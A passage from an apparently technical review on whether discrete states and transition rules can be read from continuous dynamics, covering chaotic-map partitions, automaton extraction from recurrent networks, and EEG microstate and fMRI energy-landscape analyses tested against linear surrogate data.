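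Li and colleagues search for the folds directly. In the tent map, for example, a weighting could assign +1 to every point between 1/4 and 1/2, and −1 to every point between 1/2 and 3/4. One step of the map sends both groups to the upper half of the interval, where the weights cancel. The sign change at 1/2 marks the fold. The method estimates a matrix from the data and finds such cancelling patterns as its eigenfunctions with eigenvalue zero.

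For the standard Hénon map, Li and colleagues recovered four known boundary points to within about 0.001. After they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to the map, the estimates stayed within 0.003 of the known positions, but the uncertainty in the horizontal coordinate grew from at most 0.003 to as much as 0.020.

Systems that move continuously are harder to partition, because a single short time step shows almost no folding. Li and Lan (2026), in *The Symbolic Partition of Chaotic Flows Based on Ordinal Patterns*, use ordinal patterns to find turning points in the trajectory. They build a surface from these points, record where the trajectory crosses it, and partition the crossings. This works for the Rössler, Lorenz, Lü and Chen systems, four standard models with three variables each. The finite recording of the Chen system seems to need eight labels, which Li and Lan reduce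 to four by arguing that the system's two halves would become symmetric in an infinitely long recording.

These examples all have few dimensions and little noise. Kennel and Buhl's method also assumes that the measurements describe the system's full state, and it can't correct for missing variables. A single activation measure usually leaves out most of the activation, so a partition that looks optimal for the measure need not be a generating partition for the network.

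### What a correct partition leaves open

The rule at 3/4 is true of the map and holds without exception in new trajectories. It becomes an artifact only when someone interprets a and b as two states of the system or expects the rule to hold for other cuts.

The generating partition doesn't show discrete states either. Its boundary marks the fold, which is a real feature of the map, but each label identifies only which half of the interval a value is in. Only the infinite sequence of labels determines the exact value. Someone who looked only at the transition matrix would conclude that the system was random, although it is deterministic. Kolen uses related examples of chaos to argue against extracting automata from recurrent networks.

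An exact generating partition may not exist. Li and Lan point out that mathematicians have proved the existence of such partitions only for *hyperbolic* systems, in which every direction away from a trajectory clearly stretches or contracts. Noise removes the guarantee even in those systems. *How well can one resolve the state space of a chaotic map?* (2009) explains that longer words correspond to smaller regions, until the random smearing is larger than the regions. Beyond this "finest attainable" partition, more labels don't locate the system any better. The limit varies across the state space, and *Knowing when to stop* (2012) works through an example whose best partition has seven regions.

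Noise also affects some rules more than others. With the cut at 3/4, noise would have to raise a value by more than 0.25 to make b follow b. With the cut at 2/3, even the smallest amount could do it, because a value just above the cut leads to one just below it. Two transitions that never occur in a noise-free recording can therefore differ greatly in how easily noise produces them.

A partition can also hide structure. The tent map can rise several times in a row but never falls twice in a row, and a reversed recording would do the opposite, so the continuous values reveal the direction of time. Cutting at 1/2 hides that direction because the labels behave like coin tosses, which look the same forwards and backwards.

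Arola-Fernández and Lacasa (2023), in *Irreversibility of symbolic time series*, found this in the logistic map $4x(1-x)$, which is the tent map with its values rescaled unevenly. In three million points, the labels showed no direction in time with the correct cut at 1/2, but they did with misplaced cuts on either side, most clearly at 0.6. A misplaced cut doesn't always create a direction in time. When the tent map is cut at 3/4, the gaps between successive b's are independent of one another, so the labels are reversible.

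Arola-Fernández and Lacasa also prove that when there are only two labels, words of length three or less can never reveal a direction. For example, aab can't occur a second time unless baa has occurred in between, so the two are equally common in a long record. Words of length four, such as aaba and abaa, can differ in frequency, but they aren't always enough to reveal a direction. When the logistic map's multiplier is 3.8 instead of 4, the direction first shows in words of length six. They recommend testing the continuous values directly where possible, and otherwise using more than two labels.

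## Finite-state machines extracted from recurrent networks

Unlike the tent map, which runs without input, a recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time, and each new activation depends on that symbol and the previous activation. Around 1990, researchers trained such networks on *regular languages*, the sets of strings that a finite-state machine (an *automaton*) can recognize, and then divided the activations into regions to recover the machine. This is an unusually favourable setting for finding states in activations, because a correct answer with finitely many states exists before anyone divides them.

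### Reading a machine from activations

Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in strings from the Reber grammar, a small diagram of nodes joined by lettered arrows. Each letter appears on two arrows with different successors, so the current letter isn't enough to predict the next one. After training the network on 60,000 strings, they tested it on 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3% were grammatical. The network accepted every grammatical string and rejected all the others.

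Grouping the activations by similarity produced clusters that matched the nodes of the grammar, whichever letter the network had just read. Within each cluster, smaller groups reflected the path taken to the node, information that an automaton would have discarded. The match also depended on the network being small, since a network with more hidden units than the task required could make the same correct predictions without its clusters matching the nodes.

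Path information within a state could also affect a network's predictions. In another experiment, strings were limited to eight letters, and a network with 15 hidden units learned to track length through small differences in activation. It predicted two possible continuations after TSSXXV but only one after TSSSXXV, where the other would have made the string too long.

Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, divided each neuron's range into q equal parts, which gives up to $q^N$ boxes for N neurons. Starting from the initial activation, they fed in each symbol and noted which box the network entered. They then minimized the resulting machine by merging any states that led to the same outputs for every possible continuation. Since they didn't know the right q, they tried several values and several networks, and chose the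 smallest machine that appeared repeatedly.

In one test, a program generated a random ten-state grammar that the researchers didn't look at. They extracted the same ten-state machine from a ten-neuron network at q = 2 and from a six-neuron network at q = 2, 3 and 4. Other values of q gave machines that were all different and usually had more than 100 states. The recurring machine was identical to the hidden grammar, so it correctly classified all 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols. Every trained network misclassified some of these strings, usually less than 1%.

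The same machine recurred across different partitions and networks, which is much better evidence than a single transition matrix. But preferring the smallest recurring machine makes most sense when we already know that a small machine generated the data.

### The two arguments of "Fool's Gold"

Kolen criticized these methods with two examples. One is a deterministic network with three units and no input, which outputs A when its first unit is negative and B otherwise. Kolen started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After one step the points were close together and all gave B. At the seventh step, some gave A and others B for the first time. By the seventeenth step the points were spreading along a sheet, and by the fiftieth they covered the whole attractor, the set of activations that the network settles into.

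If an analyst treats the starting ball as a single state, the extracted machine looks nondeterministic, because the ball has several possible futures even though each point in it has only one. Using smaller regions only delays the split between these futures. In the tent map, for instance, where small distances double at every step, halving a region delays the split by one step. Kolen adds that telling a nondeterministic machine with few states from a deterministic one with many is very difficult and probably intractable.

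The other example is a point moving around a circle at constant speed. An observer checks it at regular intervals and writes r if it is on the right and l if it is on the left. A point that makes a tenth of a turn between checks gives

r r r r r l l l l l

over and over. At other speeds the runs have other lengths, but within one turn the number of r's and the number of l's never differ by more than one. Call each run of r's and the following run of l's a sentence. The set of sentences from points moving at all speeds is not regular, because checking that the runs match requires counting the r's, and a finite-state machine can't count without limit. A machine with a stack can do it by adding an item for each r and removing one for each l, so the language is *context-free*.

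If an observer divides the circle into three regions, r, c and l, the same point gives sentences such as rrrrccclll. A machine that has emptied its stack to compare the c's with the r's has nothing left to compare with the l's. The language is now *context-sensitive*, a more complex class, although the motion hasn't changed. Kolen concludes that the complexity comes from the observer's choice of regions.

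The circle example is limited evidence about a single network. A point moving at one speed produces at most three different sentences with two regions, or seven with three regions, and a finite-state machine can list them all. The more complex languages appear only when Kolen pools points moving at many speeds. Kolen also constructed the three-unit network as an illustration rather than training it on a regular language, so it shows that extraction can fail but not how often it does.

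Kolen also concedes that the objection doesn't matter to an engineer who wants only the extracted machine and discards the network. Giles and colleagues were largely in that position, since they wanted to find an unknown grammar. The objection applies to anyone who presents the extracted machine as an account of how the network works.

### Clusters without learning

Even when clusters match a grammar, training may have done little to produce them. In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, Kolen (1994) gave a two-unit network random weights and fed it every Reber string of up to eight letters. The network was not trained, yet its activations formed clear clusters according to the last letters it had read.

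A simplified network with one unit shows why. Suppose it reads only a's and b's, and its activation $h$ starts between 0 and 1. Reading a changes $h$ to $h/3$, and reading b changes it to $h/3 + 2/3$. The activation is therefore between 0 and 1/3 after any string ending in a, and between 2/3 and 1 after any string ending in b. It is between 2/3 and 7/9 after strings ending in ab, and between 8/9 and 1 after strings ending in bb. The most recent letter determines the cluster, the one before it determines the subcluster, and so on.

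A recurrent network's activations will cluster by recent input if the alphabet is finite and the network's state update is a *contraction*, a map that brings all points closer together. Ordinary networks often meet both conditions, because the slope of the standard sigmoid never exceeds 1/4. In the Reber grammar, the last two letters always determine the node, so an untrained network already separates the information needed to identify the node.

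Training still changes how activations cluster. Kolen's random network groups strings mainly by their last letter, so strings ending in TS lie near those ending in XS even though they lead to different nodes of the grammar. The trained network of Cleeremans and colleagues groups activations by node, even when the letters differ. Kolen answers that training might not need to move the clusters, since an output layer could assign the correct label to each of the random ones.

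Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that the clusters in untrained networks with small weights are useful for prediction, because they correspond to the contexts of a Markov model based on recent symbols. An analyst should therefore run the same extraction on an untrained copy of the network. It also helps to choose a language in which the correct state depends on more than recent letters, such as the strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. Changing the first letter of a string changes the correct state no matter how many letters follow, but in a contracting network the two activations get closer with every letter. If a network keeps strings that differ only in their first letter in separate clusters, recent letters alone can't explain the clusters.

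### When a network must have states

In *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, Casey (1996) gave the strongest theoretical reply to Kolen by proving that a network performing a finite-state computation must organize its activations to mimic the states of the smallest deterministic machine for that computation. Casey assumed some noise, such as a computer's rounding errors, so the network has to perform the computation robustly.

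The textbook section *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* spells out the requirement. Each machine state $i$ has its own region $X_i$ of activation space. The regions don't overlap, and each has some thickness, so a slight disturbance needn't push the network out. If $f_\sigma$ is the network's update on reading symbol σ, then

$$f_\sigma(X_i) \subseteq X_j \quad \text{whenever } \sigma \text{ takes the machine from state } i \text{ to state } j.$$

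Every point in a region must therefore move into the same next region. This is lumpability with all the probabilities equal to 0 or 1. Points may still spread apart inside a region, but they can't end up in regions with different correct answers. Kolen's ball of points violates this condition, so the three-unit network isn't a counterexample to Casey's theorem. A region also doesn't have to be a single compact cluster, which fits the larger networks of Cleeremans and colleagues.

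The theorem also supports the grid method. *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, 1995) reports Casey's result that a finite number of equal boxes is always enough to separate the regions, though the number isn't known in advance. Maass and Orponen proved a related limit in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*: even arbitrarily small noise reduces the computational power of such analog systems to that of finite automata.

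Casey's theorem gives properties that a network must have if it robustly recognizes a regular language, but it doesn't establish whether a particular trained network recognizes one. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, devised a test. They began with two regions, one for accepted strings and one for rejected strings, and repeatedly split each region according to where its points went next. If every region eventually sends all its points to a single region for each symbol, the resulting machine matches the network exactly. Because they approximated the activations with a grid, they compared the largest machines at two resolutions. The machine's size should stabilize if the network has finitely many states and keep growing with resolution otherwise.

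They trained two-unit networks on the Tomita languages, seven small regular languages that serve as a standard benchmark. These were the results once each network had learned its training strings:

| Language | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid | States in Tomita's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
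| 6 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

Five of the seven networks had apparently learned languages that no finite-state machine can recognize, though each agreed with the intended language on the training strings. With more training, the networks for languages 4 and 6 settled into machines with four and three states, respectively. The other three had not settled after 10,000 passes through the data. Tomita's training sets are very small, so many languages fit them, and Blair and Pollack suggest that fuller sets might have prevented this.

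The network for language 4 became finite-state between two consecutive passes, as its weights moved by a total distance of only 0.004. Before that step the analysis gave machines of up to 2,564 states, and afterwards it gave no more than four. The activations of the network for language 5 looked scattered, with no obvious clusters, but the analysis gave a stable enough result to suggest a finite-state machine. Finite-state behaviour therefore does not require visible clusters, and the untrained networks show that such clusters can appear without it.

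### Testing the machine on new strings

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) use Angluin's L* algorithm instead of choosing a partition beforehand. The algorithm tests whether the network accepts particular strings. It assigns two string beginnings to different states when adding the same ending to both produces one string the network accepts and one it rejects. This is the automata-theory definition of a state, applied to the endings tried so far.

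L* then produces a machine, and the researchers look for a string on which its output differs from the network's. To find one, they compare the machine with a coarse partition of the network's activations, and when the two differ on a string, they run the network on it to see which is wrong. If the machine is wrong, they give the string to L* as a counterexample, and if the partition is wrong, they split one of its regions. Each state in the final machine therefore has specific strings that justify it.

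The method recovered all seven Tomita languages in under two seconds each. It was also informative when no small machine existed. For a network trained on balanced parentheses, which require unlimited counting, L* produced successive machines that handled deeper nesting, up to eight levels. It then found an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted. Another network, trained to recognize email addresses, had classified 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings without error, but the search quickly showed that it wrongly accepted "25.net". For the same network, k-means with up to 100 clusters produced a machine that rejected every string.

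In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) start with a tree that has a separate state for each prefix of the sample strings. They merge two states if the network classifies both the same way (accept or reject) and their activations point in nearly the same direction. With 300 strings, this method found the correct machine in every run for Tomita languages 1 to 6 and in three of five runs for language 7. K-means matched it on the first six languages but was close to chance on the seventh.

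For strings of the form ababab, a loose similarity threshold merged so many states that the machine accepted only the empty string. A strict threshold left many redundant states, but ordinary minimization reduced them to the correct two. Too many regions are therefore easier to repair than too few, because minimization can merge equivalent states but can't separate different states that share a label.

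Merrill and Tsilivis also found that the number of merged states tended to fall when they kept training networks that were already perfectly accurate. They suggest that growing weights push each unit towards its extreme values, which would leave only finitely many possible activations. If so, a network can become discrete gradually, and clustering may suit it better late in training than early.

Testing on new strings addresses much of Kolen's complaint that clustering ignores how the network will respond to later input. If a state combines activations that lead to different answers, some continuation will expose the error, and a deliberate search is more likely to find it than a random sample. But no finite set of tests covers every string. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that even when the extracted machine and their partition agree completely, the network may still differ from both.

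A larger problem is that networks with the same behaviour can have different mechanisms. Two networks that accept the same strings have the same minimal automaton, whether their activations form tight clusters or a scattered cloud. The automaton describes what a network computes, and it is connected to the arrangement of activations only if the network also meets Casey's robustness condition.

The circle example also matters more outside formal languages. A formal-language task fixes the input symbols and the correct answers, so a researcher can't change the language by moving a boundary. A researcher who bins the entropy or length of an activation also chooses the output labels, so successful predictions on new data confirm only a rule about those labels.

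### Discrete-looking output from a continuous mechanism

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks, driven only by random noise, to reproduce the output statistics of several hidden Markov models, which do have discrete states. The networks matched how often each output occurred, how often the output changed and which output followed which.

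Without noise, every trajectory settled at a single fixed point rather than at a separate stable point for each latent state. With noise, the activation moved around a closed loop in one direction. It moved slowly through regions where different outputs were more likely and quickly between them. In the two-state case, two large groups of neurons accumulated the noise until it activated one of two sets of three "kick neurons", which started the move to the other slow region.

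Interventions confirmed this account. Silencing the kick neurons, or removing the noise that reached them, trapped the network in its current region. Doubling their activity made the network overshoot the next region, while changes to unrelated neurons did not disrupt the switching. The slow regions therefore affect the network's behaviour and aren't just products of clustering.

The number of slow regions doesn't always match the number of latent states in the target HMM. Torre and colleagues also used chains of two to five latent states whose output probabilities shifted gradually from one end to the other. With longer chains, the networks didn't add slow regions but reproduced the finer gradations by changing how the output weights aligned with the loop. An analyst who counted slow regions would thus miss some of the latent states in the target HMM, and one who fitted that HMM to the output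 would infer slow regions that the network doesn't have. For HMMs with other arrangements of states, the networks formed several loops joining different pairs of slow regions.

The chance that these networks switch states also depends on how long they have been in the current state, which the labels don't record. Noise builds up before each move, and Torre and colleagues describe the alternation as quasi-periodic. In a Markov chain, the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on the time already spent there, so comparing visit lengths would be more likely to reveal a difference between the network and the HMM it imitates than comparing one-step transition matrices.

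## Brain states in EEG and fMRI that linear noise also produces

Neuroscientists divide resting brain activity into states and report rules for the transitions between them. They cannot check these states against a known finite-state machine, as researchers can for a regular language. Two widely used methods, one for EEG and one for fMRI, give similar results on artificial data that have no discrete states.

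### From scalp maps to syntax

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at electrodes on the scalp, typically hundreds of times a second. The voltages at one instant form a map of the electric field over the head. Some maps seem to keep roughly the same shape for a fraction of a second, then quickly change to another. Researchers call these periods *microstates*.

To find them, an analyst first computes the *global field power*, which is the standard deviation of the voltages across the $N$ electrodes at each moment:

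$$\text{GFP}(t) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(v_i(t) - \bar v(t)\big)^2}$$

The analyst keeps only the maps at peaks in field strength and groups them with a modified k-means algorithm, which compares the maps' shapes and ignores their strength and polarity. A map and its exact negative therefore belong to the same cluster. Most studies use four clusters, labelled A to D.

The four cluster centres then serve as templates for the whole recording. Each time point, including those between peaks, receives the label of the template it correlates with most strongly, however narrow the margin. Many analysts also smooth the result by relabelling any run of one label that seems too short. In *EEG microstate syntax analysis*, Haydock, Kadir and colleagues point out that this smoothing can change the order of the labels and make them a worse description of the signal.

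Smoothing also affects how long microstates appear to last. *Current State of EEG/ERP Microstate Research* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies and 6,583 people, in which average durations ranged from about 30 to 120 milliseconds. In *A Quantitative Comparison of Two Methods for Higher-Order EEG Microstate Syntax Analysis*, von Wegner, Hermann and colleagues (2026) smoothed lightly, over 14 milliseconds. Their healthy participants averaged 8,564 microstate visits in 200 seconds, or about 23 milliseconds per visit. Other analysts let the label change only midway between two peaks of field power. At twenty peaks a second, this rule makes visits much shorter than 50 milliseconds almost impossible.

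*Microstate syntax* is the study of which label follows which. Analysts usually remove repeated labels first, so that AAACCD becomes ACD and a long stay in one state counts the same as a short one. In the best-known result, from a 2005 study by Lehmann and colleagues, the cycle A→C→D→A predominated in healthy people, while the reverse cycle, A→D→C→A, predominated in people with a first episode of schizophrenia (as described by Nehaniv and Antonova, 2017, in *Simulating and Reconstructing Neurodynamics with Epsilon-Automata Applied to Electroencephalography (EEG) Microstate Sequences*). Some researchers have proposed that microstates are "atoms of thought", which would make their order a kind of grammar of thinking.

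### How to build a linear surrogate

Researchers can use surrogate data to test whether a signal without discrete states could produce the same labels and transitions. The surrogate data need to keep the relations between electrodes, because those relations determine the shapes of the maps.

The most common method uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites a recording as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency $f$, an amplitude $a$ and a phase $\theta$, which is its starting point in the cycle. To make the surrogate, the analyst adds a random phase $\varphi(f)$ to each wave and sums the waves again. For channel $j$ this gives

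$$\tilde x_j(t) = \sum_f a_j(f)\,\cos\big(2\pi f t + \theta_j(f) + \varphi(f)\big).$$

Phase randomization preserves the amplitudes, which determine each channel's autocorrelation. If all channels receive the same random phase at a given frequency, it also preserves the phase differences between channels, which determine how strongly the channels correlate at every time lag.

*Alterations in Resting-State Activity Relate to Performance in a Verbal Recognition Task* describes the procedure for one channel at a time, which was enough to compare the strength of one rhythm with people's accuracy. Microstate analysis needs random phases that are shared across channels. *Irreversible functional network deformation induced by preprocessing scheme order* explains that independent random phases in each channel destroy any genuine relation between channels. Real microstates would then differ from surrogate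 ones only because the surrogate maps had lost their spatial structure.

The other method fits a *vector autoregression*, the many-channel version of the AR(1) process from the section on quantile bins:

$$\mathbf{x}_{t+1} = A\,\mathbf{x}_t + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ contains the readings of all channels at time $t$, the matrix $A$ gives the influence of each channel on the others one time step later, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t$ is Gaussian noise that may be correlated across channels. The analyst estimates $A$ and the noise covariance from the recording, then runs the equation forward with new noise. A model with one lag preserves less of the recording's autocorrelation than Fourier surrogates do, but adding earlier time points to the equation preserves more of it.

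Both kinds of surrogate follow a linear rule that does not change over time. They have no metastable states, and their maps form a single Gaussian cloud with no gaps.

### Microstates in data without states

Linear surrogates of resting EEG produce microstates much like the real ones. In a large set of recordings, microstates from Fourier surrogates and from fitted vector autoregressions had properties largely similar to those of the original microstates, including the properties that describe change over time. The covariance between electrodes and the autocorrelation of the signal therefore seem to determine most of what a microstate analysis reports. The three classical clustering algorithms also gave virtually the same results on real EEG, while the results from a hidden Markov model differed most. The similarity among the classical algorithms' results is weak evidence for discrete states,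 because these algorithms would probably also divide continuous data in similar ways.

A simplified example shows why four templates can fit so well. Neighbouring electrodes pick up overlapping signals, so a few spatial patterns account for most of an EEG recording. Suppose there are only two patterns, X and Y, uncorrelated and equally strong on average. Every map is then a mixture $uX + vY$, and the pair $(u, v)$ is a point in a plane. The point's direction from the origin determines the map's shape, and its distance determines the map's strength. Because the analysis ignores polarity, opposite directions count as the same shape, so all shapes fit within 180°.

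Let the direction vary continuously, with no preferred values, and place four templates 45° apart. No map is then more than 22.5° from its nearest template. The share of the variance that the templates explain is the average squared correlation between a map and its template:

$$\frac{1}{\pi/4}\int_{-\pi/8}^{\pi/8}\cos^2 x\;dx = \frac12 + \frac{\sin(\pi/4)}{\pi/2} \approx 0.95$$

Four templates explain 95% of the variance of a field that has two patterns and no clusters. In real EEG, which has more patterns, the four standard templates explain about 80%. A field must have few dimensions for four templates to explain this much of its variance, but it doesn't have to jump between them.

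In *EEG microstates as a continuous phenomenon*, Mishra, Englitz and Cohen (2020) looked directly for gaps between microstates. They treated the microstate templates as directions in the space of all possible maps and measured how far each recorded map was from each template. If the states were distinct, maps would lie close to their own template and far from the others, but the distributions of these two distances largely overlapped. When field power was in its lowest 15%, maps were often equally far from several templates, so the assigned label was close to arbitrary. The labels separated better at high field power, but still weakly.

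Using only the peaks doesn't fully avoid this problem, because some peaks occur while field power is low overall. Mishra and colleagues also measured how fast the field moved through the space of maps. A system that switches between states should alternate between slow periods and sudden jumps, but they found gradual transitions.

Some apparent states can arise without correlations between channels. Betzel and colleagues had reported network states in EEG that recurred on characteristic time scales. *On the danger of detecting network states in white noise* repeated the analysis on noise that was independent across time and channels, and obtained time scales close to the original ones. White noise has no characteristic time scale, so the processing must have produced them. Fourier surrogates of real EEG gave almost the same time scales and also reproduced the patchy spatial pattern that white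 noise lacked. The replication used ordinary k-means instead of the original clustering algorithm, and its match to the spatial pattern was only qualitative.

### A rotating field that produces a cycle of labels

Linear noise with two or more channels can produce the directional cycles seen in microstate syntax, because one channel can consistently lead another. A single Gaussian AR(1) series can't favour one direction of a cycle.

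Take the two-pattern field again, and let the point $(u, v)$ turn by 30° at each step while noise disturbs it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix}_{t+1} = 0.9\begin{pmatrix}\cos 30° & -\sin 30°\\ \sin 30° & \cos 30°\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix}_t + 0.436\,\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t$$

The process is a vector autoregression with Gaussian noise. Divide the 180° of possible shapes into three equal sectors and call them A, C and D, in the order in which the rotation reaches them. Numerical integration gives the same probabilities from every label:

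| Next label | Probability |
|---|---|
| the same | 0.455 |
| one sector forward | 0.455 |
| one sector back | 0.091 |

After the repeats are removed, five out of six moves follow the cycle A→C→D→A. If the matrix rotated the point in the opposite direction, the same share would follow A→D→C→A. With no rotation, the two directions would be equally common.

The labels also repeat twice as fast as the field rotates. A full turn takes twelve steps, but the field reverses sign after six, and a field and its negative get the same label. A rhythm that repeats every 100 milliseconds would therefore produce labels that repeat every 50 milliseconds.

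EEG shows much the same timing. At rest with the eyes closed, its strongest rhythm is usually alpha, at 8 to 12 cycles a second. In *EEG microstate periodicity explained by rotating phase patterns of resting-state alpha oscillations*, von Wegner, Bauer and colleagues (2020) separated the alpha rhythm of 23 healthy adults into its amplitude and its phase, and computed microstates from each. They measured how much information a microstate label gives about the label a certain time later. Only the phase contributed to the periodic order. For the phase, this information peaked at multiples of 50 milliseconds, most strongly at 100, while for the amplitude it declined slowly without peaks.

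When the phase pattern in the continuous recordings rotated around a few points on the scalp at the alpha frequency, the four microstates appeared in periodic sequences. In a 200-millisecond example from the 2026 study by von Wegner and colleagues, the microstate labels go through the cycle A, C, D, B twice and then return to A.

The rotation and the order of the labels are both real, but an order that comes from a rotating wave is a poor basis for a grammar of thought, since nothing has to happen at the boundary between A and C. Rotation could also explain the schizophrenia result. If alpha waves rotated more often in one direction in patients and in the other direction in controls, the labels would run in opposite orders even if neither group had discrete states. Whether this explains Lehmann's finding is an open question that the original recordings could help settle.

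Linear noise can produce such a cycle, but the brain may produce it another way. The 2020 study reproduced its observations with a network of coupled nonlinear oscillators close to the point where they begin to oscillate on their own. Like the autoregression, that model is continuous, so it gives no more support to discrete microstates than the autoregression does.

### Syntax beyond the last label

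Microstate sequences clearly have more memory than a transition matrix can describe. The 2026 study measured it with the *entropy rate*, the uncertainty that remains about the next label once the previous $k$ labels are known:

$$\text{ER}(k) = H(X_{t+1} \mid X_t, X_{t-1}, \dots, X_{t-k+1})$$

For a first-order Markov chain, this value is the same for every $k \geq 1$, because only the most recent label helps predict the next one. If the value keeps falling as $k$ grows, the sequence has what the researchers call higher-order syntax. They used 200 seconds of EEG from each of 24 healthy people and 25 people with Alzheimer's disease, and compared each sequence with an artificial Markov chain with the same transition matrix.

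In healthy people, the entropy rate was below that of the Markov chains for every $k$ from 2 to 6, and the difference grew with $k$. The results for the Alzheimer's group were similar, but the two groups differed significantly at every $k$. The patients' labels were more predictable than the controls' when repeats were included and less predictable when repeats were removed.

Most of this difference seems to come from label frequencies and one-step transitions. After von Wegner and colleagues normalized each curve to remove those effects, they found no significant difference between the groups at any $k$. The patients' sequences also had extra memory, which decayed in a similar way.

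These results rule out a first-order Markov chain of labels, but they don't show that the labels follow a richer grammar. Binned AR(1) noise would fail the same test. A rotating field probably would too, because the time spent in A helps predict when C will begin. Finding out whether the extra memory exceeds what linear dynamics produce would require computing the same entropies from Fourier surrogates of the EEG.

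Short recordings can also add false syntax. Estimating ER(6) requires words of seven labels, and $4 \times 3^6 = 2{,}916$ such words are possible after repeats are removed. A sequence of 8,564 labels contains each one about three times on average. In sequences this short, the entropy rates of even the artificial Markov chains fell at $k$ = 5 and 6. The fall disappeared when the researchers generated chains of 100,000 labels. Some earlier studies used sequences of only 250 labels.

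The result also depends on the measure. *Sample entropy* is based on how often two identical words anywhere in the recording are followed by the same label. With repeats included, it was higher in the recordings than in the Markov chains, which suggests less order than the transition matrix implies, whereas the entropy rate suggested more order. The researchers attribute this disagreement to slow changes over the 200 seconds, such as drowsiness, and to small variations in how long visits last. These reduce exact repetitions but hardly affect short-term predictability.

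A model with real discrete states can also match the transition matrix. *Noisy network attractor models for transitions between EEG microstates* (2019) describes a model with four stable states, in which noise occasionally pushes the system from one to another. This simple model reproduced the measured transition probabilities but produced fewer very long visits than real recordings contain. Since systems with and without discrete states can both give realistic transition matrices, we can't determine from the matrix alone which kind of system the brain is. The distribution of visit lengths is more informative.

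### Energy landscapes from thresholded scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen across the brain, usually with one scan every second or two. *Energy landscape analysis* turns each scan into a state by labeling a brain region "on" if its signal is above a threshold and "off" if it is below. With $N$ regions, every scan becomes one of $2^N$ on–off patterns.

The analyst then fits a probability to every pattern. In Kang, Pae and Park (2019), in *Graph-theoretical analysis for energy landscape reveals the organization of state transitions*, the formula is

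$$P(V) \propto e^{-E(V)}, \qquad E(V) = -\sum_i H_i\sigma_i - \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is 1 if region $i$ is on in pattern $V$ and 0 if it is off. The numbers $H_i$ and $J_{ij}$ make the model match how often each region is on and how often each pair is on together. The "energy" of a pattern is therefore low when the pattern is common. A pattern counts as a stable state, or *local minimum*, if it has lower energy than every pattern that differs from it in one region. The patterns that lead downhill to the same minimum form its *basin*, and a scan's basin becomes its label.

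The terms "local minimum" and "energy barrier" come from physics, where a ball in a valley needs a push to leave it. In brain data, thresholding can create the valleys. Suppose two regions have Gaussian signals with a correlation of 0.5, and each signal is cut at its average. By the wedge argument used for the median split, both regions are on a third of the time and both are off a third of the time. The two mixed patterns each have a probability of one sixth. This makes "both on" and "both off" local minima, separated by an energy barrier of ln 2, or about 0.69. But the original distribution has a single peak at the point where all four patterns meet, so the supposed barrier passes through the most likely values of the two signals.

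Kang and colleagues applied the method to data from 470 people, using 19 brain regions, which give 524,288 possible patterns. They found two groups of stable states connected by a frequently visited hub. They set the threshold at zero because that gave the most local minima, a choice that favours finding several states whether or not the brain has them.

Hosaka, Hieda and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate data analyses of the energy landscape analysis of resting-state brain activity*, tested energy landscape analysis with linear surrogates. They combined scans of 1,002 people from the Human Connectome Project in pairs to get 501 samples with enough data to fit the model. They separately analysed three brain networks, of 7, 11 and 12 regions. For each sample they made three surrogates: independent Gaussian draws with the same covariance between regions as the real data, data generated by a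 vector autoregression with a single lag, and data with randomized Fourier phases.

These were the average correlations between real and surrogate results for the seven-region network. For the transition matrices, Hosaka and colleagues assigned the surrogate scans to the basins found in the real data.

| Surrogate | Energy landscape | Transition matrix, all entries | Transition matrix, without the diagonal |
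|---|---|---|---|
| independent draws | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| vector autoregression | 0.82 | 0.999 | 0.96 |
| randomized phases | 0.86 | 0.999 | 0.96 |

The landscapes match even for independent draws because the energy formula doesn't use the order of the scans. Shuffling the scans in time would leave the landscape unchanged, so its valleys can't be evidence that the brain stays in them.

High self-transition rates dominate the 0.999 correlation, because the scans were 0.72 seconds apart and blood oxygen changes more slowly than that. The last column is therefore a better test, but even independent draws reach 0.75 there, because common basins are common destinations from any starting point. Autocorrelation accounts for the improvement from 0.75 to 0.96. Hosaka and colleagues also note that a step can only lead to a neighbouring basin, which makes the matrices more alike. Similarly, a slowly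 changing series rarely skips the middle bin.

Using the real basins also makes the comparison easier. When the researchers defined basins separately for each surrogate, these matched the real ones in only 17 of the 501 autoregressive surrogates and 34 of the phase-randomized surrogates. In these cases, the correlations without the diagonal averaged 0.75 and 0.71, respectively, and varied widely.

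### What the surrogates failed to reproduce

In the example that Hosaka and colleagues examined in detail, the surrogates had the same local minima as the real scans but different basins. One energy barrier was much lower in the surrogates, and two basins that were minor in the real scans were large. The covariances matched almost perfectly before thresholding but not afterwards, so the researchers identify thresholding as the likely cause. New surrogates that matched the covariances of the on–off data reproduced the landscape and its basins almost exactly, as expected, because the model uses only those covariances and the averages.

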